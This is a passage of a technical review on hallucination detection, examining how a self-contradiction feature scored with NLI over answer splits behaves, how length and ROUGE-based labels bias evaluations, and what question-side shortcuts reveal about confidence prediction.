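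Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, studied contradiction in conversations. They collected dialogues in which the last message contradicts something the same speaker wrote earlier, and trained two kinds of model to detect the contradiction. One received the whole earlier conversation as a single text. The other compared the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and took the highest contradiction probability, as SRC does with splits.

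| Test conversations | Whole conversation | Highest over message pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

In the last test, the final message had nothing left to contradict, so the right answer was always "no contradiction". The model that read everything at once still reported a contradiction about two-thirds of the time. It had evidently learned what contradictory messages look like, without checking what they contradicted. Comparing pairs required the model to examine two specific statements, and this approach generalised much better to chatbots.

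These accuracies come from models trained on contradictory dialogues, whereas SRC uses a ready-made NLI model. The closest equivalent in the study is a model trained only on the corpora of Bowman et al. and Williams et al. When comparing pairs of messages, it was 77.4% accurate on the first test and 73.2% accurate on the chatbot conversations.

The best passage size also varies with the task. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a method that scores an answer by its lowest-confidence passage, using token probabilities instead of NLI. On question answering in one dataset, scoring by short spans gave an AUROC of 0.62 and scoring by sentences gave 0.54. On texts written from structured data, spans gave 0.49 and sentences gave 0.60.

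As a compromise, SRC could compare each sentence with the rest of the answer. A ten-sentence answer would then need ten runs of the NLI model, every pair of sentences would be separated twice, and one side would always be short. But this may work poorly with some NLI models, because Laban and colleagues found that pairing a whole text with a single sentence worked well only with the better-trained model.

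Comparing all sentence pairs is also practical for most answers. On a single graphics card, Laban and colleagues checked documents averaging 33 sentences at about 435 a minute when they compared sentence by sentence, and at 6,200 a minute when they gave the model whole documents. For longer texts, Mantravadi and colleagues filtered the sentence pairs with a quick search and ran the NLI model only on those that remained. A program could score both pairs, to find plain conflicts, and partitions, to find conflicts that involve several sentences.

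### What a maximum does to false alarms

Suppose an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of harmless splits. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K splits is 1 − 0.95^K. That is 23% for five splits, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Real errors are correlated across splits because the same sentences appear in every split. If the model wrongly labels the two sentences about Lapland as a contradiction, it will probably do so whenever they fall into different parts. Suppose 3% of harmless answers cause a false alarm however they are split, and each of the rest has an independent 2% chance of causing one on each split. The error rate for a single split is still about 5%, but ten splits give a false alarm for 21% of harmless answers, compared with 40% if all errors were independent. If all errors coincided, the rate would stay at 5%.

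More splits also find more real conflicts, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ten-sentence answers contradict themselves. Suppose also that the NLI model detects a conflict in 80% of the splits that separate the conflicting sentences, so a random split reveals it about 40% of the time, and that all errors are independent.

| Splits | Contradictory answers flagged (of 10) | Other answers flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are right |
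|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 31% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 36.1 | 22% |

Using five splits finds more than twice as many conflicts as using one. Going from five to ten finds less than one more conflict and adds about 16 false alarms.

Nie and colleagues also got many false alarms when they moved from their balanced test sets to ordinary chatbot conversations, where only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory. Their best detector found 74% of these, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were real contradictions, so it produced roughly 280 hits and 900 false alarms. It still ranked the messages well, with an AUROC of 0.87, and ranking is what matters most for a feature like SRC.

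### Scores that rise with length

If longer answers require more comparisons, their highest score also tends to be higher. Song and colleagues object for this reason to checking all pairs and treating a single conflict as decisive, because with enough statements, some pair will look inconsistent. The number of pairs rises from one in a two-sentence answer to 190 in a twenty-sentence answer.

Using five splits for every answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A two-sentence answer can be split in only one way, so all five draws return the same score, and a three-sentence answer has at most three different scores. Each split of a longer answer also contains more text that the NLI model could misclassify.

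Some of this rise with length is useful, because long answers contain more errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model on a dataset whose answers varied widely in length, the hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of answers and 85% in the longest fifth. On such data, length alone would look like a good detector of errors. The uncertainty measures in that study showed no regular dependence on length, so the effect has to be checked for each measure.

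The way researchers mark answers as right or wrong can also make an uncertainty measure look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, favours short answers. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer competed well with proper uncertainty measures when answers were marked by word overlap, but came last when a language model marked them. Pedapati and colleagues also mark answers by word overlap, and none of the features they describe is the length of the answer. If SRC rises with length, some of its apparent value could come from length alone. Comparing SRC with a plain count of sentences would show whether it does.

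The simplest remedy is to give the confidence model the number of sentences as a feature. The weight on SRC then reflects what the score adds to length. But this shifts the confidence of all long answers by the same amount, even though a score of 0.6 is weaker evidence in a twenty-sentence answer than in a two-sentence one. Adding the product of score and length as another feature lets the effect of the score vary with length.

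Another option is to subtract the expected effect of length from the score, as *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes for uncertainty measures in general. In tests on translation and open-ended writing, this usually made the measures better at identifying bad outputs, though in some cases it brought no improvement. It helped most with measures that depend strongly on length, such as the probability of the whole output. Where long answers really are worse, the score should keep some of its length trend. For summaries and mathematical reasoning, the corrected scores did keep one, similar to the trend in the quality ratings.

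A user who needs a yes-or-no warning can set a different threshold for each answer length. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold for ten-sentence answers would be the score that only 5% of consistent ten-sentence answers exceed. If each answer has ten independent splits, only about 0.5% of individual splits can raise a false alarm. Setting these thresholds is difficult because 1,000 marked answers, the number Pedapati and colleagues use for training, leave few examples of each length.

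### Other ways to combine the scores

A mean is less sensitive than a maximum to a single bad score, but it works better over partitions than over sentence pairs. Suppose harmless comparisons score 0.05 and one pair in a ten-sentence answer has a real conflict that scores 0.90. The mean over all 45 pairs is only 0.07. Random partitions separate the two conflicting sentences about half the time. If those splits score 0.80, the mean over partitions is about 0.43.

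This suggests a way to tell real conflicts from accidents of splitting. A real conflict should raise about half of the scores, whereas a misplaced pronoun may raise only one. In the invented example about Normandy, the second-highest scores are 0.88 for the contradictory answer and 0.08 for the harmless one. The highest scores, 0.93 and 0.64, are much closer together.

Using the second-highest score requires more splits, because the conflict has to show up in two of them. With ten splits and the same assumptions as in the table of false alarms, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 contradictory answers and 7.8 of the other 90, so 55% of the flags would be right. Using the highest of five scores would find slightly fewer conflicts and cause more than twice as many false alarms. The advantage of the second-highest score shrinks if the model keeps wrongly scoring the same two sentences as contradictory,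 since that error also recurs in about half of the splits, or if only one split reveals the conflict.

No published comparison of these rules exists for SRC, but there are some for related methods. Laban and colleagues gave each summary sentence the score of the document sentence that supported it best. Scoring the summary by the mean of its sentence scores gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, while using the lowest score gave 68.8%, even though one unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent. They describe their method as "highly sensitive to extrema", and these extrema may be errors of the NLI model.

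Their improved method uses the whole distribution of scores. For each summary sentence, it counts how many document sentences score in each of 50 ranges, and learns from examples how much weight to give each range. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.4%. In other versions of this method, which used a model trained only on MNLI, contradiction probabilities worked as well as entailment probabilities, at 72.6%. The idea would be easy to add to SRC. A program would sort the five split scores from highest to lowest and give them all to the logistic regression, which could then learn whether to put most of the weight on the highest score.

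*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compares several rules for combining sentence scores, where a high score means that a sentence has support. Keeping the highest score gave the best result in one test, with an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right.) But it worked badly on responses that mixed correct and false sentences, because one correct sentence could give the whole response a high score. The harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, did best on those responses, with an F1 score of 0.81. For SRC, where a high score is a bad sign, the corresponding rule would give high scores more weight than an ordinary mean does, without letting a single high score determine the result.

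*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calculates a hallucination score by subtracting the geometric mean of the claims' support from 1, but sets the score to 1 if any claim's support is zero or less. Three claims with support of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43, so the score is 0.57, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary mean. A similar rule for SRC would use the mean over splits unless one split had a contradiction probability so high that a mistake was unlikely, in which case that split alone would determine the score.

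The choice between averaging contradiction scores and taking the highest is easy to overlook. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026), a small study from January, has a formula and pseudocode that differ on this point. The method extracts the claims from an answer, paraphrases them and uses an NLI model to score how strongly each paraphrase contradicts the original answer. The formula takes the highest score among each claim's paraphrases and then averages over the claims. The pseudocode makes one paraphrase per claim and takes the highest score of any claim. If four claims score 0.05 and a fifth scores 0.90, the formula gives 0.22 and the pseudocode gives 0.90.

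Bhatt does not compare the two rules directly. The best version of the complete system had an AUROC of 0.87 on 200 examples, but it also used several other signals, so this figure can't show which rule is better. The scores also mean something different from SRC's. A faithful paraphrase should never contradict the original answer unless that answer contradicts itself, so a high score may only mean that the paraphrase changed the claim.

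## How the feature performs in a trained confidence model

Pedapati and colleagues used SRC as one of eleven features in a logistic regression and reported results for the complete regression, without testing SRC on its own. The other ten measure how much the language model's answers vary when it answers the same prompt again, or when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter.

### Eleven features and a label

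The features come from six strategies:

| Strategy | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic decoding | Keeps the prompt and has the model answer it several times |
| Paraphrasing | Translates the prompt into French and back |
| Sentence permutation | Reorders up to five sentences that contain names |
| Entity frequency amplification | Repeats a sentence that contains names |
| Stopword removal | Deletes common words such as "the" and "to", but keeps negatives |
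| SRC | Keeps the prompt and splits the answer |

If changing the prompt also changes its meaning, a different answer does not indicate uncertainty. Pedapati and colleagues checked for this on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Their NLI model classified more than 99% of the altered prompts as entailed by the original.

For each of the first five strategies, the language model gives five answers, and the program calculates two features from them. One is the number of semantic sets, which are groups of answers that entail one another. The other is lexical similarity, the average word overlap (ROUGE score) between pairs of answers. If the answers are "France" three times and "Denmark" twice, there are two semantic sets. Four of the ten pairs are identical and six share no words, so the lexical similarity is 0.4. SRC supplies the eleventh feature. Pedapati and colleagues also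 tried adding the text of the prompt, which helped little.

The logistic regression learns from 1,000 answers marked right or wrong. An answer counts as right if its ROUGE score against a reference answer is above 0.3.

### Results for the whole model

Pedapati and colleagues tested four language models on four question-answering datasets, and two summarisers, Pegasus and BART, on two collections of news articles, for a total of 20 combinations. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test general knowledge, while SQuAD and CoQA include a passage containing the answer. The baselines were seven existing measures of uncertainty or confidence, including the model's own stated confidence averaged over five attempts. The table shows the results for eight of the combinations, with the best baseline chosen separately for each performance measure.

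| Dataset and language model | AUROC | Best baseline | ECE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13b | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| CoQA, Llama-2-13b | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
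| CNN/Daily Mail, BART | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| XSUM, BART | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The trained model had the highest AUROC in all 16 question-answering tests, by 0.02 to 0.14. It did little better than guessing on BART's summaries, where a baseline that measures only lexical similarity ranked the summaries slightly better. Newer language models have long replaced all six in the study, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

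Part of the advantage probably comes from training. The logistic regression learned from labelled answers how to weight eleven features, whereas most of the baselines are single measures not trained on labels. Training matters especially for ECE because it fits the model's output to the observed share of correct answers, whereas a measure such as the number of semantic sets is not a probability. A logistic regression trained on the seven baselines together would have been a stronger comparison. The larger number of sampled answers does not explain the advantage, since giving the baselines the same number changed their AUROCs by at most 0.01.

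One of the largest reported gains in AUARC is hard to believe, although the AUROCs do not have the same problem. For Llama's answers on SQuAD, the AUARC rose from 0.37 for the best baseline to 0.68. Another baseline had an AUARC of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.58, so it ranked answers better than chance. Such a measure normally has an AUARC above the base accuracy, so the base accuracy was probably no higher than 0.28. A perfect ranking gives an AUARC of about a(1 − ln a), where a is the base accuracy. For a = 0.28, this is 0.64, so an AUARC of 0.68 would be higher than a perfect ranking could give, unless the trained model and the baselines were tested on different answers or labels.

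Pedapati and colleagues also tested confidence models on answers from a different language model than the one they were trained on. On TriviaQA, the confidence model trained on Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, close to the 0.96 of the one trained on GPT-4's. The largest drop was on CoQA, where the confidence model trained on Llama's answers scored 0.79 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.87 for the one trained on Flan-UL2's. The confidence model trained on BART's summaries of CNN articles ranked those summaries poorly, but it ranked Pegasus's summaries as well as the one trained on Pegasus's did.

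They measured transfer by AUROC and AUARC, not by calibration, which is less likely to transfer. If one language model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, a confidence model trained on the first may rank the second's answers well but still be far too confident about them. The transfer results also provide little evidence about SRC, because both language models in each test answered the same questions in the same short format.

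### SRC's place among the features

For each of the 20 combinations, Pedapati and colleagues list up to four of the most important features, ranked by the absolute size of their logistic regression coefficients. SRC is in none of the lists. Lexical similarity under stochastic decoding ranks first in ten cases, and lexical similarity under sentence permutation ranks first in the four SQuAD cases.

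In 15 of the 20 cases, four other features fill the list, so SRC could still have come fifth. The other five lists, for the four SQuAD tests and GPT-4 on TriviaQA, are shorter because Pedapati and colleagues left out every coefficient of 0.0001 or less. SRC had practically no influence in those five cases. A contradiction probability lies between 0 and 1, so a coefficient of 0.0001 could change a confidence of 0.5 by only 0.000025.

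For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, the list contains only lexical similarity under sentence permutation, which measures how similar the answer's wording stays when the passage's sentences are reordered. This feature therefore accounts for nearly all of the trained model's AUROC of 0.80, which was 0.10 above the best baseline.

SRC is probably absent largely because most answers should have been too short to split. If the program gave all these answers the same substitute score, the feature could not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

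Some answers may have been longer than requested. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, reports that models often gave long answers despite instructions to be brief. But if the feature applies only to answers that are longer than requested, the confidence model has few examples to learn from. If 20 of the 1,000 training answers (2%) had two or more sentences, perhaps only one or two would contradict themselves.

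The summaries offer a slightly better test. XSUM summaries typically have one sentence, so they have the same problem as the short answers, but CNN/Daily Mail summaries usually have several. On CNN/Daily Mail, SRC was not among the top four features for either summariser, and at least three of the four were lexical similarities for both.

Even there, a summary counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference summary, so the label did not measure what SRC is meant to detect. An accurate summary could be marked wrong for picking out different facts, and a summary could be marked correct even if it contradicted itself. Pedapati and colleagues repeated the summary tests with GPT-4 as the judge, which raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.81. However, they asked GPT-4 how similar the two summaries were, not whether the summary was true.

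No test compares the model with and without SRC, so the gains over the baselines can't be attributed to SRC. In the five cases with short lists, the gains almost certainly came from other features. The results also don't show that SRC is useless for answers of several sentences, because the study hardly tested it on any.

### Why a small coefficient can mislead

The size of a coefficient depends on the scale of its feature. The number of semantic sets among five answers runs from 1 to 5, while lexical similarity runs from 0 to 1. A coefficient of −0.5 on the number of sets and a coefficient of 2 on lexical similarity can each change the sum z by up to 2, although the second looks four times as important. Rescaling all features to the same spread before training would remove this difference in scale, but Pedapati and colleagues do not mention doing so.

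Coefficients also depend on which other features the confidence model has. If answers that vary under paraphrasing usually vary under stochastic decoding too, the two lexical similarities carry much the same information. Training may then split the weight between them, or give nearly all of it to one and leave the other with a coefficient near zero, even though either would predict errors well by itself. This matters less for SRC, which measures something different from the other ten features, but a language model that contradicts itself within an answer may also give varying answers.

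A third difficulty is that high values of SRC may be rare. Suppose SRC is high in 1% of answers and almost all of these are wrong. A large negative coefficient would then be justified, and SRC might rank first in the list while hardly affecting the AUROC. But many logistic regression programs penalise large coefficients to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. With ten such answers in a training set of 1,000, the penalty could outweigh the improvement in fit and shrink the coefficient, even though a high SRC would be a valuable warning whenever it occurred.

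A better way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much worse the model performs on new answers. A quicker way is to shuffle the feature's values among the test answers, which breaks their connection with the labels, and measure the drop in performance without retraining.

### A classifier trained on NLI scores

The closest thing to such a test is in *HalluCounter*, where Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) used a related method. They trained classifiers on NLI scores and compared different combinations of those scores. Their program has a language model answer a question up to ten times. An NLI model then scores each answer against the question and against every other answer, and the program averages the second set of scores. Each answer therefore has six features: entailment, neutral and contradiction scores against the question, and the average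 of each against the other answers.

One version of the classifier combines several kinds of decision tree, which sort answers by a series of thresholds. Another puts the six numbers into a sentence and classifies it with BERT, a small language model. The classifier labels each answer as right or hallucinated, and a majority vote decides whether the model that wrote the answers tends to hallucinate on that question.

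Urlana and colleagues drew their questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and from four datasets on mathematics, science and general knowledge from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. People marked ten answers to each of 956 quiz questions and 1,000 Kaggle questions. On these answers, the program had an F1 score of 0.74 for the quiz and 0.78 for Kaggle. The method of Manakul and colleagues, which also compares sampled answers but was not trained on these datasets, scored 0.65 and 0.67.

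The table shows the AUROC of the decision-tree version on the human-marked answers. For the quiz, the training labels came from a language model.

| NLI scores used | *Jeopardy!* | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, all three classes | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Answer and other answers, all three classes | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Both comparisons, contradiction only | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Both comparisons, entailment and contradiction | 0.84 | 0.69 |
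| All six scores | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Contradiction alone was informative, but adding entailment raised the AUROC by 0.13 for the quiz and by 0.10 for Kaggle, probably because two answers that don't contradict each other may either agree or be largely unrelated. Entailment separates these cases, and agreement between separate answers is good evidence of low uncertainty.

This benefit may not carry over to SRC, because the halves of a good answer normally cover different points and so have a low entailment score. The NLI model already calculates all three probabilities for each split, so testing this would take almost no extra computation.

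The usefulness of these scores also varied greatly with the language model. Using all six scores, the decision-tree classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 on quiz answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 0.60 on answers from the 70-billion-parameter version. A confidence model that works for one language model may need retesting when a stronger language model is used instead.

Urlana and colleagues also added two simple features, answer length and amount of punctuation. On the Kaggle questions, these features raised the AUROC of the classifier that used entailment and contradiction scores from 0.69 to 0.73, even though the program cut off all answers at 32 tokens. On the quiz, they made almost no difference. The researchers observed that the NLI model often gives long answers high scores for both entailment and contradiction, which is another reason to expect SRC to rise with length.

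### How word overlap punishes long answers

Length also affects the labels. The usual version of ROUGE in this field, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common, allowing gaps. It then divides twice the length of that sequence by the total number of words in the two texts. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of r words, its score is

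2r / (n + r)

*The Illusion of Progress* uses the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference answer. The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes the threshold of 0.3 only if it has five words or fewer. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as right.

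The five-word answer "Normandy is located in France" scores 0.33 against the reference "France". If the model adds "It has a long coast", the score falls to 0.18 and the answer is marked wrong, although both sentences are true. With a one-word reference, almost any answer long enough to split and receive an SRC score would be marked wrong, whether or not it contradicted itself. A confidence model could then learn to treat having an SRC score as a sign that the answer is wrong, whatever the score is.

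To measure this problem, *The Illusion of Progress* tested several hallucination detectors on three question-answering datasets with two sets of labels. One set used the same ROUGE threshold of 0.3 as Pedapati and colleagues, and the other came from GPT-4o-mini, a language model acting as a judge. On one dataset, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The table shows the average AUROC of two detectors. One is the length of the answer, and the other is semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

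| Detector and language model | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, Mistral | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Answer length, Llama | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Length looks like the better detector for both models with ROUGE labels, but clearly the worse one with the judge's labels. The prompts in this test contained no sample answers. When the prompt included five short examples, the AUROC of Mistral's answer length fell from 0.87 with ROUGE labels to 0.69 with the judge's labels, while Llama's barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The bias is therefore smaller when the answers are about as long as the references, which should be true of most answers in the study by Pedapati and colleagues.

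Length still helped somewhat to predict the judge's labels, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. A feature that grows with length, as the maximum over splits tends to do, would be predictive for the same reason. With ROUGE labels, it would also benefit from ROUGE's errors, so a high AUROC on those labels could not show that the feature had detected contradictions.

*The Illusion of Progress* also asked people to mark 200 answers, and they agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE. The sample included only answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so it exaggerates how bad ROUGE is in general. Over all answers, ROUGE scores separated those the judge marked right from those it marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral and 0.88 for Llama.

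### When errors in the labels matter

Wrong labels do not always favour one detector over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* separates two cases. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, they only weaken the result. Let p be the share of answers labelled right that are right, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. The formula in the study then simplifies to

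measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best detector still ranks first, provided p + q is greater than 1 and the test is large enough.

If both the detector and the labelling errors depend on length, this reassurance no longer holds. Suppose 50 short answers and 50 long ones are each half right and half wrong. SRC gives every short answer 0.1 and every long one 0.5, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the short answers are labelled correctly but all the long ones are labelled as wrong. Only 25 answers, all short, count as right, and SRC ranks them above the 50 long answers and level with the 25 wrong short ones. The measured AUROC is (50 × 1 + 25 × 0.5) / 75, or 0.83.

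A version of ROUGE that measures only recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, avoids this bias because extra words do not lower the score. According to the study, however, it rewards a model for giving several different answers. "Normandy is located in France. Normandy is located in Denmark" would have a recall of 1 and count as correct, so SRC would be penalized for flagging the kind of answer it was designed to find.

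The same reasoning applies to any other property that affects both the feature and the label. Some researchers use an NLI model to label answers. If SRC used the same model, a sentence that the model misclassified could raise the SRC score and cause a wrong label. Pedapati and colleagues have a similar overlap in their other features, because they use ROUGE to compare answers both with one another and with the reference. Unusual wording could lower both scores, which would make lexical similarity look more useful than it is.

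### Labels that fit the feature

Testing SRC requires labels that treat an answer as wrong if any part of it is false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used this rule to label 900 answers by hand. An answer may include true details that the reference does not mention, but it is wrong if it contains a false detail, even when its main point is correct. Under this rule a real contradiction always makes an answer wrong, so the label and SRC have the same target.

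They then compared automatic labels with the human ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people who marked the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81. ROUGE-L labels had a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48 with the human labels, depending on which language model wrote the answers, even with the best threshold for each model. Those thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 that Pedapati and colleagues used. The lowest was for Mistral, which wrote the longest answers.

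A capable language model is a better judge only if it is given the right rule. When Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the reference supported everything in the answer, its kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31, because it marked many true claims that the reference didn't contain as hallucinations. Its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78 when they asked it to look for contradictions and false claims instead. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed less, from 0.69–0.74 with the first instruction to 0.71–0.76 with the second.

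They also removed the additional details from a set of answers judged with the first kind of instruction, and the share of correct answers marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A judge with the wrong instruction can therefore penalise length much as ROUGE does. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic labels against a small set of human labels, and for SRC that set should include long answers.

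### An experiment that would isolate SRC

The experiment should use questions that call for answers of several sentences, such as explanations or short biographies. The program should split the same answer that the judge marks, and the report of the results should state how many answers were too short to split. People should mark a few hundred answers, and a language model with the right instruction could mark the rest. Researchers could then train five confidence models on the same answers:

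| Model | Features |
|---|---|
| A | Number of sentences |
| B | Number of sentences and SRC |
| C | Number of sentences and the ten other features |
| D | Number of sentences, the ten other features and SRC |
| E | As D, but with SRC scores shuffled among answers of equal length |

Comparing B with A shows what SRC adds for a user who has only one answer. SRC may be most useful here, since it requires no further answers from the language model, while the ten other features require 25. Comparing D with C shows whether SRC still adds anything once those answers are available. Model E preserves the relationship between SRC and length but removes SRC's connection to the individual answer. If E performs as well as D, any gain D shows over C came from length or chance.

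The gain from SRC may be small even if the feature works perfectly. Suppose model C has an AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of the wrong answers contradict themselves. If C ranks these no better or worse than other wrong answers, and SRC moves all of them below every correct answer, the AUROC rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.01. Testing both models on the same answers makes the comparison more precise. But if only 2% of the wrong answers contradict themselves, the gain is at most 0.004, and detecting it would take a much larger test.

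Researchers should therefore also examine the answers on which SRC and the other features disagree. For example, people could check answers to which model C assigns an 80% chance of being right but which have an SRC score above 0.9. If C is well calibrated and SRC adds no information, about a fifth of these answers should be wrong. If more than half are wrong, SRC detects errors that the other features miss, even if there are too few to change the AUROC much.

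## What features of the prompt add

All eleven features in the previous section measure a language model's answers. A confidence model could also use the prompt, since some questions are harder than others. Pedapati and colleagues added the prompt, up to 256 tokens, to the inputs of their logistic regression. They report, without giving figures, that performance improved slightly at best and sometimes fell. They suspect overfitting, meaning the regression learned chance patterns in its training data.

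Other researchers have since predicted a model's errors fairly well from the question alone, at least when the test questions resembled the training questions. The poor result may therefore come from how the prompt was represented in the regression. The other features may also have already carried the same information.

### Why token numbers make poor features

Before a language model reads a text, a program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Suppose "France" is number 4,000 and "Denmark" is number 12,000. If the regression receives these numbers directly, which is the likeliest reading of the paper, its sum z gains the terms

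w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₂₅₆t₂₅₆

where tᵢ is the number of the token in position i and wᵢ is the weight for that position. "Denmark" then changes z three times as much as "France" in the same position, although the numbers have nothing to do with either country. Word order causes another problem. "In what country is Normandy located?" and "Normandy is located in what country?" mean the same, but most of their words fall under different weights.

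The 256-token limit may have made things worse. In the Normandy example, the passage comes before the question, so a long passage could push the question past the limit. The Natural Questions prompts contained five worked examples. If those examples came first and were the same every time, the early tokens were identical across prompts and couldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The regression also had too little data, with only 1,000 training answers for 267 features. In an ordinary linear regression, 256 columns of random numbers would appear to explain about 26% of the variation in 1,000 training labels, but would explain none of the variation in new ones. The original eleven features need much less data. When Pedapati and colleagues cut the training set from 1,000 answers to 250, the AUROC on the question-answering datasets fell by at most 0.07.

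An embedding represents the prompt better than the list of tokens does. A small model converts the whole text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Questions about French geography would have similar embeddings, so even a linear classifier could learn that the language model usually gets them right. An embedding has about as many features as the list of tokens, so the classifier also needs plenty of training data or a penalty on large weights.

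### Predicting errors from the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well embeddings of the question predict hallucinations. Earlier studies had predicted hallucinations from a language model's internal states and treated success as a sign that the model is aware of what it knows. Seo and colleagues argue that part of this success comes from patterns in the questions, and they propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to estimate how much the question alone can explain.

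The measurement has four steps:

1. LLaMA-3-8B answers the questions in a dataset, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. A sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than LLaMA, turns each question into an embedding.
3. A classifier learns from the embeddings which questions LLaMA gets right.
4. The classifier's AUROC or accuracy on new questions is the AQE.

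The encoder never receives LLaMA's answers or internal states, and Seo and colleagues assume it is too small to store many of the correct answers. The table compares the encoder's accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Dataset | Always the more common label | Accuracy from the question | AUROC from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 54.3% | 73.3% | 0.83 |
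| Mintaka | 55.0% | 63.5% | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | 62.5% | 68.6% | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 67.3% | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| SimpleQuestions | 80.2% | 82.4% | 0.68 |
| Explain | 68.4% | 65.7% | 0.69 |

Explain contains prompts for a description of a subject, while the other five datasets contain questions about short facts. An AUROC near 0.7 means the question helps rank answers but seldom justifies predicting the less common label. On Explain, the classifier was less accurate than always guessing the same label.

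Such a small encoder can do this by using several shortcuts. It can use the subject of the question, because in ParaRel, which covers 31 kinds of fact, LLaMA gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. It can also use the type of question. In Mintaka, LLaMA answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that asked for a number, and a guess is far more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question.

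Incomplete answer keys create a less useful shortcut. For a ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, the key lists only physics. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the program marks those correct answers wrong. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about a person's field are often labeled wrong, without learning anything about LLaMA's knowledge.

Seo and colleagues describe reliance on all these shortcuts as benchmark hacking, which is too harsh for confidence estimation. If a model often gets history questions wrong, lower confidence on history questions is correct, though coarse, because the model may still answer questions about Abraham Lincoln well. Learning the gaps in an answer key, however, is useful only within the benchmark.

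### Unfamiliar questions

The coarse patterns can fail when the subject changes. In ParaRel's usual test, the training and test questions come from the same 15 domains. When Seo and colleagues tested the classifier on the other 16 domains, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. They made similar changes to three other datasets and also tested a classifier that reads LLaMA's internal states.

| Dataset | Change | AUROC from the question | AUROC from internal states |
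|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 |
| Mintaka | New domains, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 |
| Explain | New domains | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 |

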